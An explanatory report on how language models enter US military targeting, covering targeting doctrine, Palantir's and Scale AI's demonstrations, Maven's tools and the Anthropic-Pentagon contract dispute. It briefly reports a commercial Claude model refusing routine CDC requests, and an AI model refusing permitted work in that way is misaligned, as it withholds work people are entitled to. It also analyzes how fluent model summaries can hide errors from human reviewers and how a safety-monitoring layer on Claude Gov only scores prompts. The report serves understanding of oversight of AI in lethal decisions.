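# Language models in military targeting: chat interfaces, agents and the persuasive force of fluent recommendations

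## How a military target is chosen and where a language model enters

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, in what order and with what means. In the US armed forces, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers, planners and commanders pass along a growing file on each proposed target until someone with the authority approves a strike. Since 2023, armed forces have connected large language models to the data behind those files. These models, which chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, learn from huge amounts of text and write answers piece by piece by predicting what comes next. In targeting, they summarize reports, answer questions about the battlefield, propose plans and help draft the files.

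Such tools are decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, stated the official position, as quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The value of that assurance depends on what information those humans see and how they interpret it.

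### From the commander's request to the tasking order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* uses an outline by Shashank Joshi of The Economist to describe the American process in six steps. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into tasking orders for the units that will carry it out.

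Under the official US procedure for joint targeting, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), steps may overlap, and much of the work is moving an object through a series of lists. The object is first nominated, then becomes a candidate once analysts have described it well enough. It formally becomes a target only when an officer with the proper authority validates it. It then goes on the joint target list or, if some limit applies (such as a ban on cluster munitions), on the restricted target list. Units nominate targets from those two lists for a given period, and the joint force commander approves a single ranked list.

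A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other places that the law or the rules of engagement protect. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the regional commander approves the list and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and a barracks can become a school, so the lists need constant updating.

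Before a candidate reaches the joint target list, intelligence agencies may vet it to judge whether the file describes the object correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) lists four regular participants: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. They vote only on accuracy, not on whether a strike is wise. They normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty candidates, or 48 hours if the request is urgent. Commanders could skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs warned in 2016 that this might significantly increase their risk. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 doctrine describes vetting as an optional step for targets that the commander thinks are easy to mischaracterize or that may also serve civilians,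 on the ground that vetting every target strains the agencies.

Validation is the legal and operational check on a target. A lawyer advises on whether the target is lawful and what restrictions to attach, and the validating authority, typically the senior operations officer, decides. This check happens twice, first to validate the target for planning and again, closer to the strike, for engagement.

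Weaponeers calculate which weapon, and how many of them, would do the intended damage, given the target's size, shape and hardness and the angle and altitude of delivery. Certified analysts estimate the harm to civilians and their property, using up to five levels of analysis, the last of which produces a casualty estimate. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The Joint Chiefs do not allow the decision to authorize a strike to rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the theater, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

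Planning a day's air sorties has followed a 72-hour timeline for decades, according to CSET. Dynamic targeting is the procedure for targets that appear unexpectedly or that planners left off the current schedule. It requires the same work to be done within the current day, sometimes in much less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence in dynamic targeting but accept less documentation.

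### What a target package contains

The file on a proposed target is its target package. American forces keep it as an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages with maps, images, aimpoints, weapon options, the collateral damage estimate, legal information and, after a strike, the damage assessment. A good deal of the folder is prose, and was so before anyone put a language model near it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require written entries under these heads:

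| Entry | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Significance | The target's value to the adversary |
| Description | Features that distinguish it from similar or neighboring objects |
| Functional characterization | What it does for the adversary, including any civilian use that continues alongside |
| Expectation | How a strike would affect the wider system, how long recovery would take, what advantage or disadvantage would follow, how the adversary would react |
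| Critical elements | The parts it needs in order to work |
| Collateral damage considerations | Protected sites nearby, population, effects on power and communications |
| Intelligence gain or loss | Concerns about what a strike would cost or yield in intelligence |
| Sources | The reporting behind the entries |

Analysts must date each entry and mark its reliability level. If they forget to choose one, the database fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged". The sample entry in the standards describes a facility as important to the enemy's fuel system and breaks off at the word "because". Targeting therefore already involved written reasons, but using a machine to draft them in seconds is new.

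Few commanders can read every folder in full, so staff condense the contents into briefs. A sample slide from Van Hoofstat (2018), in *Targeting*, shows how short a brief can be. For a strike on a headquarters, it gives a target number, a type of bomb, the desired effect ("neutralize"), a level 5 collateral estimate with the figures 250 and 12, and one sentence saying that the strike will weaken a force's ability to attack civilians in Tripoli. The two figures are apparently expected casualties by day and by night, since the slide permits a night attack only. Someone has to decide which details go on such a slide. Summarizing long files is one of the tasks language models do most readily, so the brief is an obvious place to use one, as are the written entries in the folder.

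The information in a target folder can go out of date. For deliberate plans, analysts need to recheck target graphics only every five years unless another rule or need sets a shorter interval. In a crisis, they must recheck all relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin. Much of the folder's data comes from a central store, the Modernized Integrated Database. The Defense Intelligence Agency began work on a replacement in 2018 and, as Defense One (2024) reported, expected it to be fully operational in 2026. Errors in an outdated record carry over into whatever an analyst or a model writes from it, and old data appears to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

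### Boxes, scores and sentences

Reviewers' software used to show mostly symbols. A track display marks objects on a map with their position, speed and identity, and often with a confidence score, which measures how strongly the sensor data match a category such as "truck". Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting, still works partly this way. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes computer-vision models that search live drone and satellite video and mark each potential target with a yellow box. The user selects a target, then compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other asset that could strike it, with help from an algorithm that ranks the options.

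A box and a score show a reviewer which label the software assigned, but not why. To test the label, an analyst has to find other evidence. Voss gives two examples in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*. An analyst with a blurry image can request electronic intelligence on the same coordinates to see whether any emissions match a known military radar. An analyst with a radar signal can request imagery, which may reveal a large apartment complex nearby.

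Suppose the screen also shows a paragraph: "The truck in the box is probably a missile launcher. It left a known storage site two hours ago and has stopped where launchers stopped twice last month. An intercepted call mentions a delivery." This helps the reviewer, because each claim can be checked and a false one may stand out. But the paragraph also connects scattered facts into a story that points to a launcher, and a reviewer who already has three reasons to believe it may not look for more evidence. "Probably" sounds like an experienced analyst's judgment, whether or not any evidence was weighed. And if bakery vans use the same road and stop at the same place, nothing in the paragraph would show that this had been left out.

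### How a model produces the paragraph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. In training, developers adjust billions of the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast body of text, then adjust them further so that its answers score well with human raters or automatic checks. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which improves results on hard problems, but they generate this reasoning one token at a time too.

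Training makes true answers more likely on many subjects, but nothing in the procedure checks a finished sentence against the world. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, so it can complete "the building serves as" just as fluently with poor evidence or none as with good evidence. Presenting a false statement or an invented source as fact is usually called hallucination.

A reviewer who doubts a sentence in an analyst's report can ask the analyst what it is based on. The analyst may rationalize, but has sources on file and remembers reading them. A model asked the same question generates more text, which might not report what produced its original answer.

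A model's training data does not include this morning's reports, so systems commonly use retrieval to supply them. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers from those passages, usually with citations that a reviewer can open. Retrieval makes fabrication less likely but does not prevent it. The search may also miss the one report that matters or return an old one, and the model may cite a document that does not support its claim.

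A chat assistant answers, then waits for the person to decide what to do next. An agent carries out a task over several steps. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database query. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model produces an output that ends the task. An agent told to prepare strike options might look up the target, check the no-strike list, find out which aircraft are in range and draft three courses of action (alternative plans for the commander) before anyone reads its output. If the first lookup returned the wrong building, all three plans would be based on that mistake, and the reviewer would see them only once they were finished. Palantir offers Maven's users both kinds of tool.

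### The model and the rest of the system

A system like Maven uses different kinds of software for different tasks, though public argument about AI in targeting tends to treat it as a single AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, divides the work into separate tasks: fusing intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, creating and testing courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage, and assessing strikes afterward. Computer-vision models, often trained on specialized sets of images, put boxes and labels on video. Data fusion combines records from radar, intercepts and imagery into one picture; at US Central Command, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Neither job requires a language model. Project Maven began in 2017 with the analysis of drone video, and the parts that fuse data and assess damage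 are older than any language model in the system, as Defense One points out.

Accounts differ on what the language model adds. Defense One, relying on Joshi, describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps synchronize the other modules and does not directly recommend targets. CSIS reports a larger role. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An anonymous official at the same agency told her that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The difference between these accounts may matter less than it seems, because a model that never nominates a target still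 influences the choice if the commander knows the target mainly through the model's summary.

Distinguishing the parts of a targeting system helps in tracing errors. A vision model can mislabel a school bus as a troop carrier. A fusion system can attach an old record to a building that has since changed hands. A language model can change "possible" in a report to "confirmed" in a summary. All of these errors can appear in one paragraph, written in the same even tone, and a reviewer who reads only that paragraph cannot tell them apart.

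### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice with less checking than its accuracy warrants. It includes acting on a wrong recommendation and overlooking a danger because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Either can lead to deaths in targeting. A reviewer with automation bias might approve a strike on a misidentified building, while one with algorithm aversion might dismiss a correct warning that the building is a clinic.

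Commanders need appropriate reliance from their reviewers, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raising or lowering trust across the board would not achieve this. For language models in targeting, the question is whether written reasons help reviewers catch errors or make errors easier to accept. In principle, an experiment can answer it. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same recommendations, some sound and some faulty, with written reasons for one group and only labels and scores for the other. If the reasons help, the reviewers who read them will reject more of the faulty recommendations and still accept the sound ones. If those reviewers accept more of both, the reasons have persuaded them without helping them tell sound recommendations from faulty ones.

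## What Palantir's and Scale AI's demonstrations and documents show

Most of what the public knows about how these tools word their answers comes from the companies that sell them. On April 25, 2023, according to Straight Arrow News' *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*, Palantir released a video of its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Maven's users now reach language models through this software. In the video, a military operator monitoring Eastern Europe handles a threat by typing requests to a chat assistant. CSIS describes the scenario as illustrative and the capabilities as planned for the future. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, six days before the release, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar (2023), also listed help with operational planning among the future uses of language models.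 The video was also advertising, and two weeks later Fortune (2023) reported that Palantir's shares had risen by as much as 21 percent after the company previewed the product.

The platform's screens listed three freely available language models, which Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* identifies as FLAN-T5 XL, GPT-NeoX-20B and Dolly-v2-12b. They have 3 to 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and are far weaker than the models Palantir offers now. The wording of the 2023 answers therefore matters less than the order of the steps, which later demonstrations largely kept. Palantir did not name the vision model it used, and the accounts do not fully specify which component did what, so part of this description is inference from how engineers usually build such systems.

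### The 2023 demonstration, exchange by exchange

The operator receives an alert that military equipment has massed in a field 30 kilometers from friendly forces (AI News, 2023). This step does not need a language model, since a simple rule can raise an alarm when the number or position of detected vehicles is unusual. The operator asks for more details and gets a satellite image in which an object-detection model has located an enemy tank, according to *Battlefield Chat*. Anyone can look at the image and judge whether the marked shape is a tank, but the image doesn't show how many earlier alarms were false.

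Next the operator asks which enemy units are in the region, and the video's narrator says that the operator uses AI to "build out a likely unit formation". NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* retells what may be the same scenario from a March 2026 report in Wired. In that account, the answer was an armored battalion, judging by the pattern of equipment. The vision model supplies vehicles and positions, but "battalion" is a claim about organization, and it implies commanders, supply trucks and perhaps more tanks that no image has shown. To check it, the operator would need the vehicle count and a reference on how the enemy equips its units. AI News reports that every response keeps links to the underlying data records, so the operator could probably open the sightings, but these alone would not show why a battalion fits them better than a smaller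 unit or a repair yard.

The operator then requests new imagery with a resolution of one meter or better, and the system sends an MQ-9 Reaper drone. The language model probably turns the operator's sentence into a request that specifies a location and a resolution. This step is the easiest to check, because a wrong location would show on the map and the drone collects new evidence. The video shows a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank. This confirms one tank but not a battalion, and none of the accounts mentions anyone revisiting the earlier guess.

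Once the tank is confirmed, the operator asks for three courses of action "to target this enemy equipment". The answer lists an F-16 strike, long-range artillery and a ground team with Javelin anti-tank missiles, and AIP sends these options up the chain of command. Software can look up which aircraft, guns and troops are within range, and a language model can describe each option in a sentence or two. A commander can check the distances and the ammunition. But because the operator asks for three ways to target the tank, all three options are attacks, and none is to watch it for another hour.

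The commander picks the ground team. The operator asks for an analysis of the battlefield for a platoon and a Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle, and the system plots a route to the tank. The operator also asks how many Javelins "Team Omega" has, which a database lookup can answer correctly if the unit has kept its record current. The route is harder to judge. Software can calculate one from terrain data, but a planner would want to know which threats and road conditions the calculation included.

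One of the last requests is to assign jammers to each of the "validated high-priority communications targets". Matching jammers to enemy radios by range and frequency is a standard optimization problem, and a specialist could check the pairs one by one. The word "validated" implies that someone has already approved the targets, but the published accounts do not show that step. They also differ on who gives the order. AI News lists it among the operator's requests to the assistant, while in *Battlefield Chat* the commander tells an electronic warfare specialist to jam the tank's communications.

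Finally, the operator asks for a summary of the plan. By this point the material includes the system's own earlier answers, so the summary could present the guess about the battalion to the commander as fact.

Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* criticizes the video because the operator seems to do little more than nod along, and Vice's criticism is similar. This describes the video fairly but is weak evidence about real operators. Palantir wrote a scenario in which the tank was real and the options worked, so the operator had nothing to object to. Viewers would have learned more from a video with a decoy tank.

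### Palantir's demonstrations since 2025

Later demonstrations use stronger models and more outside software. For an industry day hosted by NATO's Maven team in November 2025, three companies connected their products to an unclassified version of Maven in about three weeks. Palantir published the results in March 2026. Alan Thompson, a technology commentator who is enthusiastic about AI but uneasy about its military use, discusses them in *Integrated AI* (2026).

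The French company Safran.AI supplied a vision model that had marked 12,000 objects in satellite images. A user typed a request for detections of "tum22s", apparently the Russian Tu-22M bomber, and an assistant returned two matches within seconds. The user could open both images to check whether they showed bombers. But if the vision model had labeled a third bomber as a transport plane, the search would have missed it, and the answer would have given the user no reason to look for it.

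Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, demonstrated a workflow that runs from request to analysis. An operator draws an area on the map and says what to look for and how urgently. The company's software writes the flight plan, and the drones send back video and detections. The operator then gives an assistant a group of detections, along with reference documents on how Russian forces are organized. This repeats the battalion question of 2023, but with the improvement that a reviewer can read the reference documents the assistant was given.

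The British company Hadean demonstrated planning software that gave language models the positions of forces, data on their equipment, the mission's objectives and allied doctrine. The models drafted courses of action, and the software simulated each one and compared the results. The comparison gives a commander more to go on than three sentences about a jet, a gun and a missile team, but it covers only the plans that the models drafted.

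NDTV also describes a 2025 demonstration in which Claude wrote an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone strike. Journalists had covered that operation heavily, so a model would have had plenty of material, whereas an analyst writing about a single building in a closed country often has very little.

In May 2026, Palantir gave a demonstration in London to Janes, a defense publisher. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect the remaining steps from sensor to weapon. A Palantir representative gave the example of a message over Link 16, a military data network, that goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defense business,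 said the military customer decides how much to automate, within legal bounds. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A small screen has room for little more than a picture and a few sentences, so the choice of sentences matters a good deal.

### The language-model tools in Maven

Drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, CSIS names four Maven tools that use language models: Threads, Agent Studio, Logic and Machine-Assisted Disclosure. The descriptions of the first two match Palantir's public manuals for its general products almost word for word, so the manuals are probably a good guide to the military versions, though settings on classified networks may differ.

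Threads answers questions about documents that the user uploads. Palantir's *AIP Threads [Beta]* suggests using it to summarize intelligence reports, mission reports and operational plans, as well as personnel policies and grant applications. The product was still in beta testing. Palantir's *Getting started* describes two ways it can read a document. In one mode, the model receives the full text, which may be too long for it to process at once. In the other, the software cuts the text into overlapping excerpts of about 4,000 characters, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model only the excerpts closest in meaning to the question. This works well for finding a fact in a long report. But if page 3 identifies a building as a command post and page 40 notes that the source has been unreliable, a model asked about the building may receive only the excerpt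 from page 3.

Agent Studio lets users build assistants with their own instructions, data and tools. Palantir has since renamed the general product AIP Chatbot Studio and now calls the assistants chatbots instead of agents, according to Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio*. The chatbots can still read from and write to other applications, so a product's name doesn't reliably show whether it only answers questions or also carries out tasks.

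Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building and testing small functions that run on a language model. A headquarters could use it, for example, to turn every incoming report into a paragraph in a standard format. The staff who write the instructions would decide what that paragraph includes, so two headquarters with the same model and reports could produce different accounts of the same target.

Machine-Assisted Disclosure helps decide which intelligence the United States may share with allies. It tracks the rules, handles requests and sends out releasable products, and its policy library runs on a language model. It can affect what an allied officer knows about a target, though it does not recommend targets.

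### Donovan

Scale AI, known for labeling AI training data, sells a competing product called Donovan, which began as a chat assistant for military documents. According to the company's description, reproduced in Ohio State University's *Donovan*, the software takes in emails, intelligence reports, orders and satellite imagery, analysts ask questions in a chat window, and Donovan produces a summary report or a course of action. In a webinar notice, *Donovan* (2023), Scale AI promised to help operators act "in minutes instead of weeks" and said that the system was taking in more than 100,000 pages of live data.

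Thompson describes a Donovan demonstration set in the Taiwan Strait. A user asks for ships behaving unusually, then for courses of action in a scenario about the jamming of imaging radar. Donovan generates three, including a flyby by a P-3 Orion patrol aircraft and using a submarine or other underwater asset. Palantir's demonstration has the same format and also gives three options.

A slide deck from Scale AI (2024), marked confidential and later posted on Jack Poulson's Substack newsletter, calls Donovan a "Digital Staff Officer". Its listed tasks include first drafts, courses of action and "support targeting", but the deck does not explain what that support involves. The current product page, Scale AI's *Donovan*, is mostly about agents, which customers can build themselves or pick from a catalog that includes "Artillery Capabilities" and "Mission Analyst". In a sample screen, an agent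 draws on a database of world news events, retrieves and filters passages, and gives them to a Llama model, which begins its answer by reporting an escalating situation with three "key flash points". The visible text does not define a flash point or state how many candidates the agent considered.

### The safeguards that the vendors claim

Both companies emphasize source links most. On an earlier version of its *Donovan* page, Scale AI told customers to "have confidence in the model's answers" because the answers came with citations. The 2024 slides go through a standard list of security risks for language models and present the citations feature as the remedy for overreliance. That assumes users will open the links, but users who rely too heavily on the machine are the least likely to do so.

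Software can attach a link to each record it gave the model, and these links reliably show what the model received. The model can also write citations itself, but those are generated text, like the rest of its answer. The model writes at least some of the citations in these products. According to Palantir's manual for Threads, "the model has been instructed to provide citations", and users should verify its answers. Donovan's sample agent has an instruction to "always cite sources". Models usually follow such instructions, but testing is needed to find out how often the cited page supports the sentence.

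Access controls limit what a model can read and do. According to AI News, AIP applies each user's permissions and role as well as the classification markings on the data. This protects secrets and keeps an assistant from taking unauthorized actions. It also means that two officers may get different answers to the same question if only one has access to a particular report. The accounts do not describe any warning to the officer without access that something is missing.

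Audit logs record what operators and the AI did. Sankar told the senators that a reliable audit trail was necessary for accountability, and an investigator would want one after a bad strike. A log can show that an officer opened a source and clicked "approve" eleven seconds later, but not how the officer interpreted the source. It also can't stop a strike unless someone reads it in time.

Customers can also choose their model. On the unclassified system at NATO's industry day, the menu included versions of GPT-5 and Llama 4. CSIS found far less choice on the classified networks where Maven operates, and Anthropic had supplied all of Maven's language models up to that point. A choice of models helps most when customers can compare the models' errors on their own kind of work, and Palantir and Scale AI both sell tools for this.

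Palantir's *AIP overview* adds explanations to the list, saying they help users "understand and trust the outcomes". But a commander needs users to distrust the outcomes that are wrong.

### Rejected options, doubts and missing data

A human staff officer briefing a commander can expect to be asked "What else did you consider?" and "How sure are you?" The published accounts of the demonstrations contain little to answer either question. They list the options the software produced but not the ones it discarded. The 2023 formation is "likely", with no indication of how likely or what would count against it. A more useful answer about the battalion might have added, for example, that cloud hid half the field, that the last radar pass was nine hours old and that a repair yard would look similar.

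Missing data is easier to overlook in a paragraph than on a map, which can gray out a valley that no sensor has covered.

The demonstrations also give no error rates. Vice and Engadget pointed out in 2023 that Palantir had not explained how it would deal with hallucination. Scale AI's current page shows figures on a sample screen that compares two models. The larger model has a factual accuracy of 0.91 and a hallucination rate of 0.14, against 0.81 and 0.24 for the smaller. The page does not describe the test, and the numbers may be placeholders. Each model's two figures add up to more than one, so they cannot be the shares of correct and invented answers in a single set. The 0.14 may instead mean that about one in seven of the larger model's answers contains something invented.

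## Which assistants US and allied forces have fielded since 2023

The US armed forces use language models in two settings. Office chatbots run mainly on unclassified networks, and almost anyone with a military login can use them. The models inside Maven also run on classified networks, alongside the intelligence that targeting staff use. Readers can learn little about targeting from public user counts without knowing which setting the counts cover.

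| System | Network | Language models | Users | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT, from June 2024 | Unclassified | No fixed vendor | Air Force staff and others with a military identity card | Letters, background papers, code |
| CamoGPT, from 2024 | Unclassified and secret | Hosted by the Army | Army staff | Searching and drafting documents |
| Ask Sage, in an Army workspace from 2024 | Unclassified | Many, from several vendors | Army staff | Drafting, contracting, code |
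| GenAI.mil, from December 2025 | Unclassified | Gemini, then also ChatGPT and Grok | Intended for more than 3 million people | Planning, policy, logistics and administration |
| Maven Smart System, with Claude from late 2024 | Unclassified, secret and top secret | Claude, then ChatGPT and Grok | Over 100,000 in September 2026 | Intelligence, targeting, logistics, command and control |

### Office chatbots

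The services started with their own experiments. In June 2024 the Air Force opened NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the Pentagon's main unclassified network, to learn how staff would use it and how much computing it would need. The Air Force planned to retire it at the end of 2025. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center built CamoGPT, which the Army's training command was using to search training materials for references to diversity and inclusion, Wired reported in March 2025. That use is far removed from targeting, but a chatbot on a secret network can summarize an intelligence report as easily as a training manual.

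Ask Sage is a commercial product that offers many vendors' models through one interface. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, founded the company.

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give everyone the same tools, starting with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data. The announcement describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, and a person familiar with OpenAI's side gave filling out travel forms as an example. The 3 million figure cited for GenAI.mil is the number of service members, civilian employees and contractors it is meant for, not the number who use it.

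Officials who use GenAI.mil differ about how much it helps. One told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home replaced four hours on government systems. The same official complained that GenAI.mil could not build agents, although staff from its task force had taught sailors in Hawaii to build them that July. Access may vary by unit.

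Another official had told the team to bring in only products that they had "run through AI at least once". Nothing suggests that this office handles targets, but a similar order in a targeting staff would put a model's wording, or at least its edits, into every brief the commander read, without any change to the targeting software.

### Claude on classified networks

Claude came closer to operations. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the model to classified networks through AIP. The best official account of its use comes from a lawsuit. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In an April 2026 order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*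 (2026), an appeals court wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Neither court specified the operations.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The commercial model can refuse requests that are routine in government work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when Claude rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic also runs software that can detect harmful use of the commercial model and sometimes intervene. The equivalent software on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

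That left the contract as the main limit on use. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban.

Each new Claude model had to pass tests before operational use. The Pentagon and the cloud providers gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of people and a baseline from other models. Published results from those comparisons would be more informative than any vendor demonstration.

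### The dispute over two contract terms

The relationship broke down over a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, an office product. During talks in fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. In its court complaint, Anthropic stated that the Pentagon had previously agreed to both bans.

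On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the formal decision followed on March 3. The designation is meant to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, justified the decision by arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

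Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its models after the Pentagon deployed them. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had stayed within his authority, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

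One of the three appeals judges dissented, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Because the appeals case concerns a separate law, the victory in California did not put Claude back on military networks.

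The two bans affected target packages less than people might think from the publicity. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not seem to stop an officer from using a model to summarize a file before making a decision. US forces were using Claude in the Iran campaign while the two sides argued.

### Which models serve Maven now

Replacing Claude took most of the year. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September 10, Michael put the move at about 90 percent complete across classified systems and said that Maven had switched "months ago", Vincent reports. The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article carried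 by the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

ChatGPT and Grok appear to be the successors to Anthropic's models. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Scientific American, and later added limits on surveillance after criticism. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Google also has an agreement covering classified networks, but Michael did not name Gemini among the models Maven's users had tried.

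Michael was Anthropic's main opponent in the negotiations, so his praise for its replacements calls for some caution. He also described what users liked and how fast the models ran, which don't measure accuracy. A tired reviewer may be especially likely to accept a fast, pleasant answer too easily.

Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. The models may be interchangeable for this work, or nobody may have compared their output closely enough to notice a difference. Palantir, which sells the software around them, also had good reason to offer reassurance.

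The exact date of Maven's switch is not public, so for part of 2026 an outsider cannot tell whether Claude or a successor produced a given summary. Models differ in how often they invent facts and how they express doubt, so testing Claude would give someone investigating a strike poor evidence about a summary that Grok produced.

### What Maven's user numbers count

Maven had more than 20,000 reported users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports later figures from James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, of about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months. Starting from 20,000, growth at that pace would give roughly 50,000 users in January and 127,000 in September, so the official figures fit the claim fairly well.

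Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran and said that the Pentagon was extending Maven to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. The Marine Corps went further on October 1, under an order that lets anyone in the listed commands, at any level, get an account on each network they are cleared to use (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Access on that scale adds users quickly, but the published totals do not separate daily users from people who tried Maven once, or show how many ever open one of its language-model tools.

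Maven's user counts cover people doing very different jobs. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. The platform holds troop records and supply data as well as drone video, and the Marine Corps describes it as supporting every function of a joint force. A supply officer checking fuel stocks and an analyst building a target folder each count as one user. Stanley told the September conference that the military was already "really good" at tactical uses and that his own work was shifting toward logistics. If he succeeds, the share of users who work on targets will probably fall even as the total rises.

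Productivity figures are also hard to connect to language models. CSIS cites an assessment of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir announced Claude for classified networks only in November 2024, so most of that gain presumably came from computer vision and putting the data in one place.

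### NATO, Britain and Israel

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. Its communications agency made the purchase for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs NATO's military operations. NATO's announcement listed targeting, intelligence fusion and planning among the uses, and language models among the technologies, but didn't name a model. The unclassified system at NATO's industry day offered a choice of models, but officers at the headquarters may not have the same choice.

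Unlike a national headquarters, an alliance headquarters relies on member states for most of its forces and much of its intelligence, and those states keep their own rules on what they may attack. A paragraph a model drafts there could therefore reach a national officer who cannot open all the reports it draws on.

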